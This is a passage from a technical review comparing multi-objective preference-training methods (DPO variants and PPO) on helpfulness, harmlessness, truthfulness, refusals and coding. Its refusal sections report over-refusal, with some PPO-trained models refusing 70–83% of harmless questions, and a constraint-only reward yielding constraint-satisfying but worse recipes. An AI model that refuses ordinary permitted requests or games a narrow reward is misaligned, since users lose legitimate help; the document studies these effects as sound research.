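The helpfulness labels depend only on the gap in r₁ between two answers, so log Z(x) cancels, as it does in DPO. Let Δ be the gap in β log( π/π_ref ) between the preferred and rejected answers, and let m be the gap in their harmlessness scores. The loss is

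```
loss = − average of log σ( ( Δ − w₂ m ) / w₁ )
```

The harmlessness model thus supplies a margin for each pair of answers. If both weights are 0.5 and the more helpful answer is 2 points more helpful but 3 points less harmless, the loss pushes Δ towards 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5. The policy learns to favour the less helpful answer, which is correct for this trade-off, even though the other answer is labelled as preferred.

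In tests on safety and long-form question answering, Zhou and colleagues trained one policy for each set of weights and compared the resulting Pareto fronts. A Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy beats on one criterion without losing on another. With simulated labels, MODPO's front was at least as good as that of online RLHF with the same weighted sum. MODPO was generally better on helpfulness and RLHF slightly better on harmlessness. On the safety task, training one policy took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with RLHF. On question answering, it took 9.4 hours with MODPO and 34.0 with RLHF. MODPO doesn't use reinforcement learning, but it still needs a reward model for every criterion except one.

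Zhou and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that preferences combine linearly. Their proof is more general than their method, because it allows any function of the prompt and answer in place of w₂r₂. In the accurate/detailed example, developers could use labels for accuracy alone, give accuracy a weight of 2 and set the function to −d + 2ad. MODPO would then learn the whole reward, including the interaction. But somebody has to supply that function, and a reward model trained on labels for detail alone would not contain the term 2ad.

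Developers also cannot capture the interaction by letting w₁ vary with detail, because the unknown term β log Z(x) would then be divided by a different number for each of the two answers and would no longer cancel.

### Conflicting labels and conflicting gradients

When an answer wins overall but loses on one criterion, ordinary DPO reinforces its weakness along with its strengths. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in image generators with multi-reward conditional DPO, which gives the model a list of outcomes for each pair, such as "win tie" for a win on beauty and a tie on matching the prompt. The model learns which image to favour under each list. When generating images, developers request a win on every criterion. To stop an easy criterion from dominating, the team randomly replaced some outcomes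 with ties during training.

The method outperformed the baselines with 18% of the training data on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3% on SDXL. Even when trained only on conflicting pairs, it did better than ordinary DPO trained on randomly chosen pairs.

But the reward that the model learns is again a sum. Jang and colleagues derive it, up to a constant for each prompt and list, as

```
r = w₁ γ₁ r₁ + w₂ γ₂ r₂ + …
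```

where γ is 1 for a requested win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The request changes the sign of each criterion's contribution, but the value of beauty doesn't depend on how well the image matches the prompt. The loss also includes every pair in both orders, with the outcomes reversed the second time. Swapping the overall winner and loser therefore leaves it unchanged, so the overall label, which might reveal how people combine the criteria, has no effect. The outcomes themselves are signs of differences between reward scores, so something still has to score or compare the images on each criterion.

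Another approach gives each criterion its own DPO loss. Minimising a weighted sum of these losses can improve one criterion while worsening another, because their gradients point in different directions. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACO, which corrects the direction of each update.

Suppose a model has two parameters. The gradient of its quality loss is (1, 0), that of its conciseness loss is (−0.5, 1), and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted gradient is (0.7, 0.2). A small step against it lowers the quality loss at a rate of 0.70 but raises the conciseness loss at a rate of 0.15. RACO adds a correction that favours the criterion doing worst. With the correction size the team used for Qwen3-4B, the corrected gradient is (0.57, 0.46), and a small step against it lowers both losses, at rates of 0.57 and 0.18. RACO also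 caps each criterion's share of the correction at its chosen weight, so that a criterion with a small weight doesn't dominate it.

Chen and colleagues tested RACO on about 93,000 pairs of summaries. People had judged quality, and the shorter summary was labelled more concise. The two labels disagreed in 60% of the pairs. With unequal weights, the competing methods generally improved the more heavily weighted criterion but worsened the other, while RACO improved both. On a safety dataset, GPT-5.1 judged RACO's answers better than those of the competing methods in most settings. These experiments used no reward model in training because the labels came from people or a simple length count.

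RACO affects the path training takes more than where it ends up. Its correction shrinks to zero as the weighted gradient does, and Chen and colleagues proved that training converges to points where the weighted sum of the losses is stationary.

Such a sum need not produce an interaction. Suppose that one set of labels depends only on accuracy and another only on detail, with all six pairings of the four kinds of answer equally common in both. If the policy can represent any distribution, the weighted loss is lowest when the interaction is exactly zero, whatever the weights. If people judge overall quality instead, training on that single loss can produce an interaction, as in ordinary DPO. AuxDPO, the earlier repair for a limited policy, also changes the loss, but the policy still has no interaction in the accurate/detailed example.

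### A separate output head for each criterion

A language model's last layer turns its internal representation into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes MAH-DPO, short for multi-action-head DPO, which has one such layer, or head, for each criterion on top of a shared network. The heads start as slightly different copies of the original layer. Pairs labelled for one criterion, such as accuracy or engagement, train that criterion's head, and all the pairs train the shared network. When the model writes, it combines the heads' logits in a weighted sum, so users can change the weights without retraining.

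The equally weighted heads and MODPO solved similar shares of maths problems (72.5% and 72.8%), but the heads scored higher for engagement (87.3% against 73.7%). Shen and colleagues also trained on pairs where helpfulness and honesty favoured different answers. Ordinary DPO on the pooled pairs lowered the helpfulness score from 0.58 to 0.34 and the honesty score from 0.30 to 0.07. The equally weighted heads scored 0.61 and 0.35, about the same as MODPO's 0.61 and 0.34.

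These are good results for conflicting criteria. A head can learn any interaction that its own labels contain, but adding the logits doesn't create an interaction between a head trained only on accuracy and one trained only on detail. MAH-DPO does not need a reward model during its DPO updates. However, the team labelled some of the training pairs with process reward models, which score an answer step by step, and took the other labels from existing annotations.

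### Merging finished policies

Developers can also train an entire policy for each criterion and combine them afterwards. For a weighted sum, there is an exact formula. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, use it in a method called multi-objective decoding. If π₁ is the best policy for r₁ and π₂ is the best policy for r₂, with the same reference model and β, then the best policy for w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ is proportional to

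```
π₁(y|x)^w₁ × π₂(y|x)^w₂        where w₁ + w₂ = 1
```

Each policy equals π_ref exp(rᵢ/β) divided by a normalising constant for the prompt. If the weights sum to 1, raising each policy to the power of its weight and multiplying the results leaves one copy of π_ref, with the weighted rewards added together in the exponent.

The formula applies to whole answers, but Shi and colleagues approximate it by combining the policies one token at a time. Suppose both policies start accurately half the time. After an accurate start, one adds detail 90% of the time and the other 10%, while after an inaccurate start both add detail half the time. With equal weights, combining their probabilities token by token makes 50% of answers accurate, whereas the exact formula makes 37.5% accurate because the policies' probabilities of adding detail differ after an accurate start.

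Averaging the networks' parameters instead of their probabilities takes less computation. Shi and colleagues showed that these averages do not always include the best policy for a weighted sum. In their test with three equally weighted criteria, multi-objective decoding achieved a 12.8% higher overall reward than parameter averaging. Multi-objective decoding did worse than online RLHF on the combined reward when balancing harmlessness and humour.

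Merging can reproduce an interaction if one of the policies already contains it. In the accurate/detailed example with β = 1, developers could train one policy for accuracy, a second for detail and a third for having both. Multiplying the squares of the first and third policies, then dividing by the second policy and by the square of the reference model, gives the exact best policy for 2a − d + 2ad. With only the accuracy and detail policies and a uniform reference model, no choice of powers would give this policy.

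The separate policies aren't enough to apply a nonlinear rule, such as taking the lower of two scores, because they don't determine the constant that such a rule needs for each prompt. Even when the constants are known, which score is lower depends on the finished answer, so developers can't apply the rule by simply combining logits token by token.

### Nonlinear rules for averages

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, found a way to use merged policies with a family of nonlinear rules called p-norms:

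```
( α₁ r₁^p + α₂ r₂^p )^(1/p)        with p no greater than 1
```

Here α₁ and α₂ are weights that add up to one. With p = 1, this is a weighted sum. Lower values of p favour balanced scores, and the result approaches the lowest score as p approaches minus infinity. For example, with equal weights and p = 0.5, scores of 4 and 0 give 1, while scores of 2 and 2 give 2. The weighted sum gives 2 in both cases.

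Their method first defines a target set of average scores whose p-norm is high enough. It measures the current policy's average scores and finds the nearest point in the target set. The direction from the current averages to that point gives the weights for a new weighted sum, and the method merges the single-criterion policies using those weights. It then measures the averages again and repeats the process. Xiong and Singh ran seven rounds on Llama 2 7B, estimating the averages from 100 samples.

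With p = 0.5, the projection method came closest to the target for all five sets of weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, and for four of the five on harmlessness and humour. At equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, its distance from the target was 0.015, compared with 0.103 for ordinary multi-objective decoding and 1.314 for reinforcement learning on the p-norm of each answer's scores. The reinforcement learning baseline had to replace negative scores with zero, which may have left it with little to learn from. The test also measured average scores, which only the projection method optimised directly.

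The p-norm here applies to each criterion's average score across answers, not to individual answers. If half of a policy's answers score 4 and 0 on two criteria and the other half score 0 and 4, both averages are 2, so the policy counts as perfectly balanced even though every answer is lopsided. The practical version of the method makes each policy by merging single-criterion policies for a weighted sum of the criteria. The nonlinear rule determines the weights but doesn't make one criterion depend on another within an answer. The merging needs no further training, but training the single-criterion policies involved PPO on three reward models.

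Setting a minimum level for a criterion can have the same limitation. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy offline on pairwise labels to do as well as possible on one criterion while keeping the average chance of winning on the others above a threshold. The threshold determines how much weight each of the other criteria gets, and once those weights are fixed, the best policy depends on a weighted sum of an answer's chances of winning on each criterion. A threshold for accuracy would make accurate answers more common, but it would not teach the policy to leave detail out of the inaccurate ones.

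### Fresh pairs with the weights in the prompt

With online sampling, developers can choose the rule that labels the pairs. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, trained one policy to follow many weightings of the criteria. At each step, their method, MO-ODPO, draws random weights, such as 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for harmlessness, and puts them at the start of the prompt. The policy writes two answers, and a reward model for each criterion scores both without access to the weights. The answer with the higher weighted sum of scores becomes the preferred one in a DPO update.

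The experiments used PaLM 2 models on chat and summarisation, at 11 settings of the weights. MO-ODPO had a better Pareto front than prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning, averaged reinforcement-learning policies and a method based on supervised fine-tuning. Averaging the parameters of policies trained separately with online DPO gave higher scores than MO-ODPO on each single criterion, but worse trade-offs between criteria.

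The policy learns that the value of a criterion depends on the weights in the prompt, but within any one prompt, the labels still come from a weighted sum. Because the DPO loss receives only the winner, developers could replace that sum with a gate or another nonlinear rule without changing anything else. For example, if the rule ranked answers by 2a − d + 2ad, where a is accuracy and d is detail, the more detailed of two accurate answers would win, while the more detailed of two inaccurate answers would lose. Gupta and colleagues did not test such a rule. If it used learned scores, it would need a fixed zero point, which their rescaling of the scores to between roughly 0 and 1 doesn't supply.

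Always picking the higher-scoring answer also discards the strength of a preference. The rewards a + d and a + d + ad rank the four kinds of answer in the same order, so they would produce identical labels, even though only the second contains an interaction. To preserve the difference, developers could pick each winner at random using Bradley–Terry probabilities, or ask people which of the new answers they prefer overall.

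## Which setup has done better when the two were compared on several criteria?

Neither setup has consistently done better. In a broad comparison from 2024, PPO beat DPO on reasoning and coding but did worse on truthfulness. Some later comparisons were nearly tied, and in one, PPO made a model more helpful but less truthful than it was before training. Most of these studies score each criterion separately, so they provide little evidence about how criteria interact. The most relevant evidence comes from tests of whether a model refuses only the requests it should, and from coding tasks in which a program must pass every check.

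New answers alone helped considerably in the controlled experiments described earlier, so a win for PPO over offline DPO is not by itself evidence that a separate reward model helps.

### Early evidence for PPO

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained the 13-billion-parameter model TÜLU 2 with both methods on five preference datasets. PPO's reward model learned from the same comparisons that DPO used, and PPO's prompts came from the same dataset. They tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The table shows PPO's score minus DPO's in five of those categories. In the sixth, factual knowledge, the two methods always scored within a point of each other.

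| Training data | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
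| Average | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

PPO did better than DPO at coding on all five datasets, so coding is its most dependable advantage. Its safety advantage comes almost entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, in which volunteers vote on answers. Ivison and colleagues suggest that these volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. Training on their votes lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, PPO's safety score was on average 0.2 points lower than DPO's.

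Much of PPO's reasoning gain comes from training on Nectar, a dataset of model-written answers, which also led to its eight-point loss in truthfulness. The PPO-trained models were far more likely to write out their reasoning step by step, and the researchers think this may explain their higher reasoning scores. If so, the gain comes more from writing out the steps than from learning people's preferences better.

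The choice of data mattered more than the choice of method. DPO's overall average ranged from 54.7 on Chatbot Arena to 61.0 on UltraFeedback, while PPO beat DPO by at most 1.2 points. The UltraFeedback labels came from averaging separate ratings of each aspect of an answer. With DPO, they worked slightly better than labels based on one overall rating, which gave an average of 60.3. Averaging adds no interaction between the aspects, so a method that could learn only additive preferences would have lost little on this dataset.

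A better reward model also improved the results of PPO training only slightly. Ivison and colleagues replaced the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same UltraFeedback comparisons. The gain from using the reward model to pick the best of several answers rose from 5.8 to 10.3 points, but the average score after PPO training rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. The clearest improvement was on school maths problems, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%.

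*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), whose experiments covered safety and code, gives a theoretical reason to expect PPO to do better: DPO can favour an answer that the reference model never writes, as in Song and colleagues' example. This weakness concerns answers missing from the data rather than how criteria combine.

### More helpful but less truthful

PPO's results were more lopsided when Shen and colleagues compared it with MAH-DPO, their method with a separate output head for each criterion. They trained Llama 3.1 8B for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. PPO maximised an equally weighted sum of three normalised reward scores, while the DPO-based methods learned from UltraFeedback pairs labelled for each criterion. The test scores come from learned reward models and are averaged over three runs. The last column is the sum of the three scores.

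| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.189 | 1.07 |
| DPO on the pooled pairs | 0.604 | 0.306 | 0.201 | 1.11 |
| MODPO | 0.618 | 0.348 | 0.233 | 1.20 |
| MAH-DPO, equal weights | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.248 | 1.26 |
| PPO on the equal-weight sum | 0.676 | 0.292 | 0.146 | 1.11 |

Shen and colleagues take PPO's result as a sign that keeping the criteria separate is better than optimising one combined reward. Summing the scores did allow a gain on one criterion to outweigh losses on the others. Helpfulness rose by 0.096 while the other two scores fell by a total of 0.055, so the sum still went up.

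But the weighted sum doesn't explain PPO's result. MAH-DPO reached a higher total, so a perfect optimiser of the sum would not have produced PPO's result unless a larger KL penalty cancelled MAH-DPO's advantage. MODPO also optimises a weighted sum, and it improved all three criteria. Normalising the rewards might have given helpfulness more weight during training than it has in the last column, but helpfulness would need nearly five times the weight of each of the other criteria for PPO's result to score higher than MAH-DPO's.

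Much of PPO's shortfall therefore probably comes from the optimisation or from errors in the learned rewards. Two more experiments could separate the possible causes. One would use online DPO with winners chosen by the same sum, which changes the optimiser but keeps the combination rule. The other would keep PPO and change the weights in the sum.

The three scores were positively correlated across the test set. The correlation was weakest between helpfulness and truthfulness, at 0.49, and truthfulness fell the most. However, these correlations may mix answers to different prompts, and they don't show whether the more helpful of two answers to the same prompt tended to be less truthful. Lu and Jiang's covariance rule depends on that comparison.

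### Near-ties on the same data

In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared DPO and PPO on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model in two ways, which gave ten starting points. For the preference data, GPT-4 scored pairs of Chinese answers on relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, and the answer with the higher average became the preferred one.

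The team evaluated the trained models on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark. With GPT-4o as the judge, DPO and PPO each did better from five of the ten starting points, and both averaged 5.7. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, DPO did better from eight of the ten, but its average lead was only 0.05 points.

Jin and colleagues also trained the models on two existing Chinese preference datasets. With GPT-4o as the judge, DPO did better than PPO in 13 of the 20 comparisons. The largest gap was on a version of Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 4.55 after DPO and 3.66 after PPO.

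These results are evidence against a general advantage for PPO. They don't test interactions between criteria, because the labels weighted the four criteria equally and the comparison uses overall benchmark scores.

Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025) report a similar result for a Polish language model in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*. PPO with a Polish reward model they had built brought no improvement over DPO, and they chose a DPO variant that adds a penalty when the preferred answer becomes less likely than under the reference model. The report gives no figures for the comparison, and the team mainly wanted a consistent style of answer, so this is weak evidence about which setup handles several criteria better.

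### Conflicting figures on conciseness

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO with DPO and two other offline methods on five criteria. These were factuality, safety, conciseness, the diversity of a model's answers, and proactivity, which measured whether a refusal also offered safe alternatives or guidance. The team trained LLaMA 7B on about 20,000 comparisons, roughly half about general instructions and half about safety. PPO's reward model learned from the same mixture. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged each answer against a reference answer.

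Janiak and colleagues conclude that DPO holds up better than PPO on factuality when the prompts differ from those in training, while PPO best balances conciseness with proactivity. DPO's refusals were more constructive. On one set of harmful requests, the judge rated 56% of them at least as proactive as the reference, compared with 22% for PPO.

The other conclusions are less certain because the paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for PPO. The table shows how often the judge rated an answer at least as good as the reference. The first set comes from the paper's results by method and the second from its list of error rates.

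| Criterion and test prompts | DPO | PPO, first set | PPO, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality, similar to training | 77.9% | 76.2% | 76.8% |
| Factuality, AlpacaEval | 63.4% | 58.9% | 65.7% |
| Factuality, harder instructions | 82.7% | 74.5% | 84.2% |
| Conciseness, similar to training | 49.0% | 64.2% | 30.6% |
| Conciseness, AlpacaEval | 31.7% | 58.4% | 17.1% |
| Conciseness, harder instructions | 31.1% | 58.7% | 18.0% |

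PPO is much more concise than DPO in the first set of figures but much less concise in the second. On new kinds of prompt, PPO is less accurate than DPO in the first set and slightly more accurate in the second. The judge was also least reliable on conciseness, agreeing with human annotators only 63% of the time.

### Learning when to refuse

The value of a refusal depends on the request, as in Tanwar and Atanasova's tests of reward models. A model that treats refusal as equally good for every request makes the same kind of mistake as an additive score, which ignores interactions between criteria.

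Both methods learned this dependence in Janiak and colleagues' experiment. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests from two datasets not used for training. In best-of-16 selection, PPO's reward model picked the best of 16 answers from the original fine-tuned model.

| Method | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 58% | 91% |
| Best-of-16 selection | 45% | 74% |
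| PPO | 18% | 2% |
| DPO | 11% | 2% |

On ordinary prompts, DPO wrongly refused at most about 2% of the time and PPO at most about 5%. Best-of-16 selection, which uses the reward model only to choose among the original model's answers, helps separate the reward model's effect from that of training. It achieved much less than PPO, perhaps because the original model seldom wrote refusals that could be selected. DPO achieved results similar to PPO's without using an explicit reward model or generating new answers during training.

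*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO and PPO for training separate policies that were then combined, and PPO did much worse. With each method, they trained one policy to be helpful and another to be unhelpful, using the same comparisons with the labels swapped. Subtracting the second policy's parameters from the first's gave a "preference vector" for helpfulness. They made another for harmlessness in the same way and added both to the original model.

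Learned preference models scored the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o measured how often each model refused harmless factual questions from the benchmark TruthfulQA.

| Model | Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | DPO | 1.39 | 3.59 | 16% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | PPO | 1.89 | 5.48 | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 2.00 | 3.25 | 10% |
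| Llama 3.1 8B | PPO | 2.47 | 5.93 | 70% |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 1.34 | 2.47 | 26% |
| Mistral 7B | PPO | 0.32 | 3.11 | 83% |

On both Llama models, PPO had better average scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, but it refused about 70% of the harmless questions and was worse at telling when to refuse. Comparing only the two averages would miss this weakness.

The separate rewards may have hurt performance more than PPO itself did. Tanwar and Atanasova found that a reward model trained only on harmlessness comparisons can favour refusal almost regardless of the request. PPO would then train the policy on a reward that barely depends on the request, and adding a helpfulness vector afterwards might not restore that dependence. Janiak and colleagues, by contrast, trained their reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The two experiments also used different models and test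 questions, so this explanation needs a direct test.

PPO's vectors were also much harder to reproduce than DPO's. Liang and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3.1 8B with three random seeds and measured the similarity between the resulting vectors, where 1 means the same direction. DPO's vectors scored 0.999 for both criteria, while PPO's scored 0.26 for helpfulness and 0.21 for harmlessness. Both versions used the vectors at full strength, and PPO might have done better with a different setting.

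The study also compares five complete methods on Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o scoring helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Method | How it trains | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless questions refused | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | PPO on separate rewards, then merged policies | 5.8 | 8.6 | 19% | 31 hours |
| Safe-RLHF | PPO for helpfulness with a limit on harmfulness | 5.9 | 8.4 | 21% | 19 hours |
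| BFPO | DPO variant with a joint ranking of both criteria | 5.4 | 5.9 | 7% | 1 hour |
| DPO-safe-first | DPO with safety-first labels | 5.6 | 6.5 | 7% | 1 hour |
| Preference vectors | DPO on separate criteria, then combined parameters | 6.1 | 8.0 | 10% | 4 hours |

DPO-safe-first is the most relevant to interactions because its labels contain a gate. The preferred answer is the more helpful one if both are safe, and the more harmless one otherwise. The model seldom refused harmless questions, but its harmlessness score was well below those of the PPO-based methods. Liang and colleagues included it as a simple baseline, and none of the PPO-based methods used the same rule, so the result doesn't show which kind of training learns a gate better.

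### When an answer must pass every check

A program is correct only if it passes every test, which makes correctness a conjunctive criterion. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of learning from such tests. All the methods trained on newly generated programs without a learned reward model, and they differed only in how they used the test results.

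GRPO needs one reward per program. This can be an all-pass reward, which is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, or a pass-rate reward, which is the share of tests it passes. The team's own method, POLPO, uses a DPO-style loss and ranks one program above another only if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. If program A passes tests 1 and 2, B passes test 3, and C passes test 1, POLPO ranks A above C but does not rank B against either. The loss is the same as DPO's when there is only one ranked pair. When there are several, minimising it raises the total probability of all the complete rankings that agree with those pairs.

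The team first used a small policy that filled in three branches of a fixed program. In the hardest version, the program had to label each number from 1 to 60 as "Fizz" if it was divisible by 3, "Buzz" if by 11 and "FizzBuzz" if by both, and return any other number unchanged. Each number was a separate test. Only 33 is divisible by both, so a program that handles everything except this combination still passes 59 of the 60 tests.

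After 153,600 sampled programs, GRPO with the pass-rate reward passed 98% of the tests on average but had only a 0.03% chance of labelling 33 correctly, while POLPO's chance was over 99%.

The table shows in how many of the five runs the policy reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program within 512,000 samples.

| Method | Divisors 3 and 5 | Divisors 3 and 7 | Divisors 3 and 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
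| GRPO, all-pass reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO, pass-rate reward | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| POLPO | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The all-pass reward matches the goal exactly but gives GRPO no learning signal until it samples a fully correct program. The POLPO loss had the same problem when Yamashita and colleagues gave it only all-pass rankings, and it never reached the target either. When they ranked programs by pass rate instead, POLPO succeeded in three of five runs on the hardest version, compared with one for GRPO. Both the loss and the choice of comparisons therefore seem to have helped, though five runs is a small sample.

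POLPO also outperformed GRPO on MBPP and APPS, two benchmarks of real programming problems, in both the share of programs that passed every test and the average share of tests passed. It also outperformed an online DPO baseline trained on all the ranked pairs. A DPO-style loss can therefore work well without a learned reward model when an answer must meet every condition, at least if the model trains on new answers that are checked exactly. The experiments don't include offline DPO.

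Instructions with several constraints pose a similar problem. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO and GRPO using the same prompts, constraints and checking programs. DPO learned from pairs of answers written by five other models, in which one answer met every constraint and the other missed at least one. GRPO's reward added up the results for the separate constraints, so it didn't express the requirement that all of them be met together. Because of this difference in training signal, the comparison can't isolate the effect of online training.

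Pyatkin and colleagues also applied GRPO to a TÜLU 3 model that had already gone through DPO on general data. Its score on IFBench rose from 25.5 to 44.6, but its score on AlpacaEval, which tests general chat, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. They give the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, where models trained this way tend to meet the constraint but write a worse recipe. Meeting the constraint is of little use if the reader can't follow the recipe, but a reward based only on constraints doesn't account for this. They suggest adding a preference reward model to balance constraint-following and response quality.

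*IF-CRITIC* (2025) comes closer to the data a direct test would need. It used both DPO and GRPO with instructions whose constraints apply together, follow one another in sequence or depend on a condition. An overall score would still mix the three kinds, so finding out which method handles dependence better would require scoring the conditional constraints separately, both when the condition holds and when it doesn't.

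### Differences other than the training method

Several of these studies used matched comparisons, but tuning is harder to match because PPO has more settings. Ivison and colleagues found that the strength of the KL penalty mattered a good deal for PPO. Janiak and colleagues followed an existing PPO set-up and tuned only that penalty, because false refusals rose steeply when the policy drifted too far. Shen and colleagues took their PPO set-up from an earlier study. Swamy and colleagues' experience with learning rates suggests that poor settings can hurt DPO too. A fairer comparison would give each method the same number of trial runs and report how much the results vary between runs.

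The way researchers combine criteria can also hide a difference between the methods. Jin and colleagues averaged the criteria when they made the labels, and Shen and colleagues added up the rewards for PPO. When criteria are simply averaged or added, a method that can't learn interactions is at little disadvantage. Liang and colleagues trained on each criterion separately, so the training data for DPO and PPO didn't show how people weigh the two criteria together.

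In the table, "both" means that PPO used a learned reward model and new answers while DPO used neither.

| Study | What differed | Data and tuning | Do the criteria interact? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues | Both | Same comparisons; KL penalty tuned for PPO | No, separate benchmarks | PPO 2.9 points better on coding, 2.5 worse on truthfulness |
| Shen and colleagues | Both | Same source of data; PPO set-up from an earlier study | No, equal-weight sum for PPO | PPO more helpful than MAH-DPO, but less honest and truthful |
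| Jin and colleagues | Both | Same comparisons | No, equal average in the labels | Tie with one judge, DPO slightly ahead with another |
| Ociepa and colleagues | Both | Polish preference data | No, mainly style | No improvement from PPO |
| Janiak and colleagues | Both; best-of-16 selection tests the reward model without PPO | Same comparisons; only the KL penalty tuned for PPO | Only refusal with the request | Both learned when to refuse; figures on conciseness conflict |
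| Liang and colleagues, preference vectors | Both | Same dataset; vectors at full strength | Refusal with the request, but separate training for each criterion | PPO refused 70–83% of harmless questions, DPO 10–26% |
| Yamashita and colleagues | Loss and use of test results; all methods online, no learned reward model | Same number of sampled programs | Yes, every test must pass | POLPO, with a DPO-style loss, beat GRPO |
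| Pyatkin and colleagues, GRPO after DPO | Extra online training with exact checks | Different data for the two stages | Constraints add up in the reward | IFBench up from 25.5 to 44.6, AlpacaEval down from 33.5 to 21.3 |
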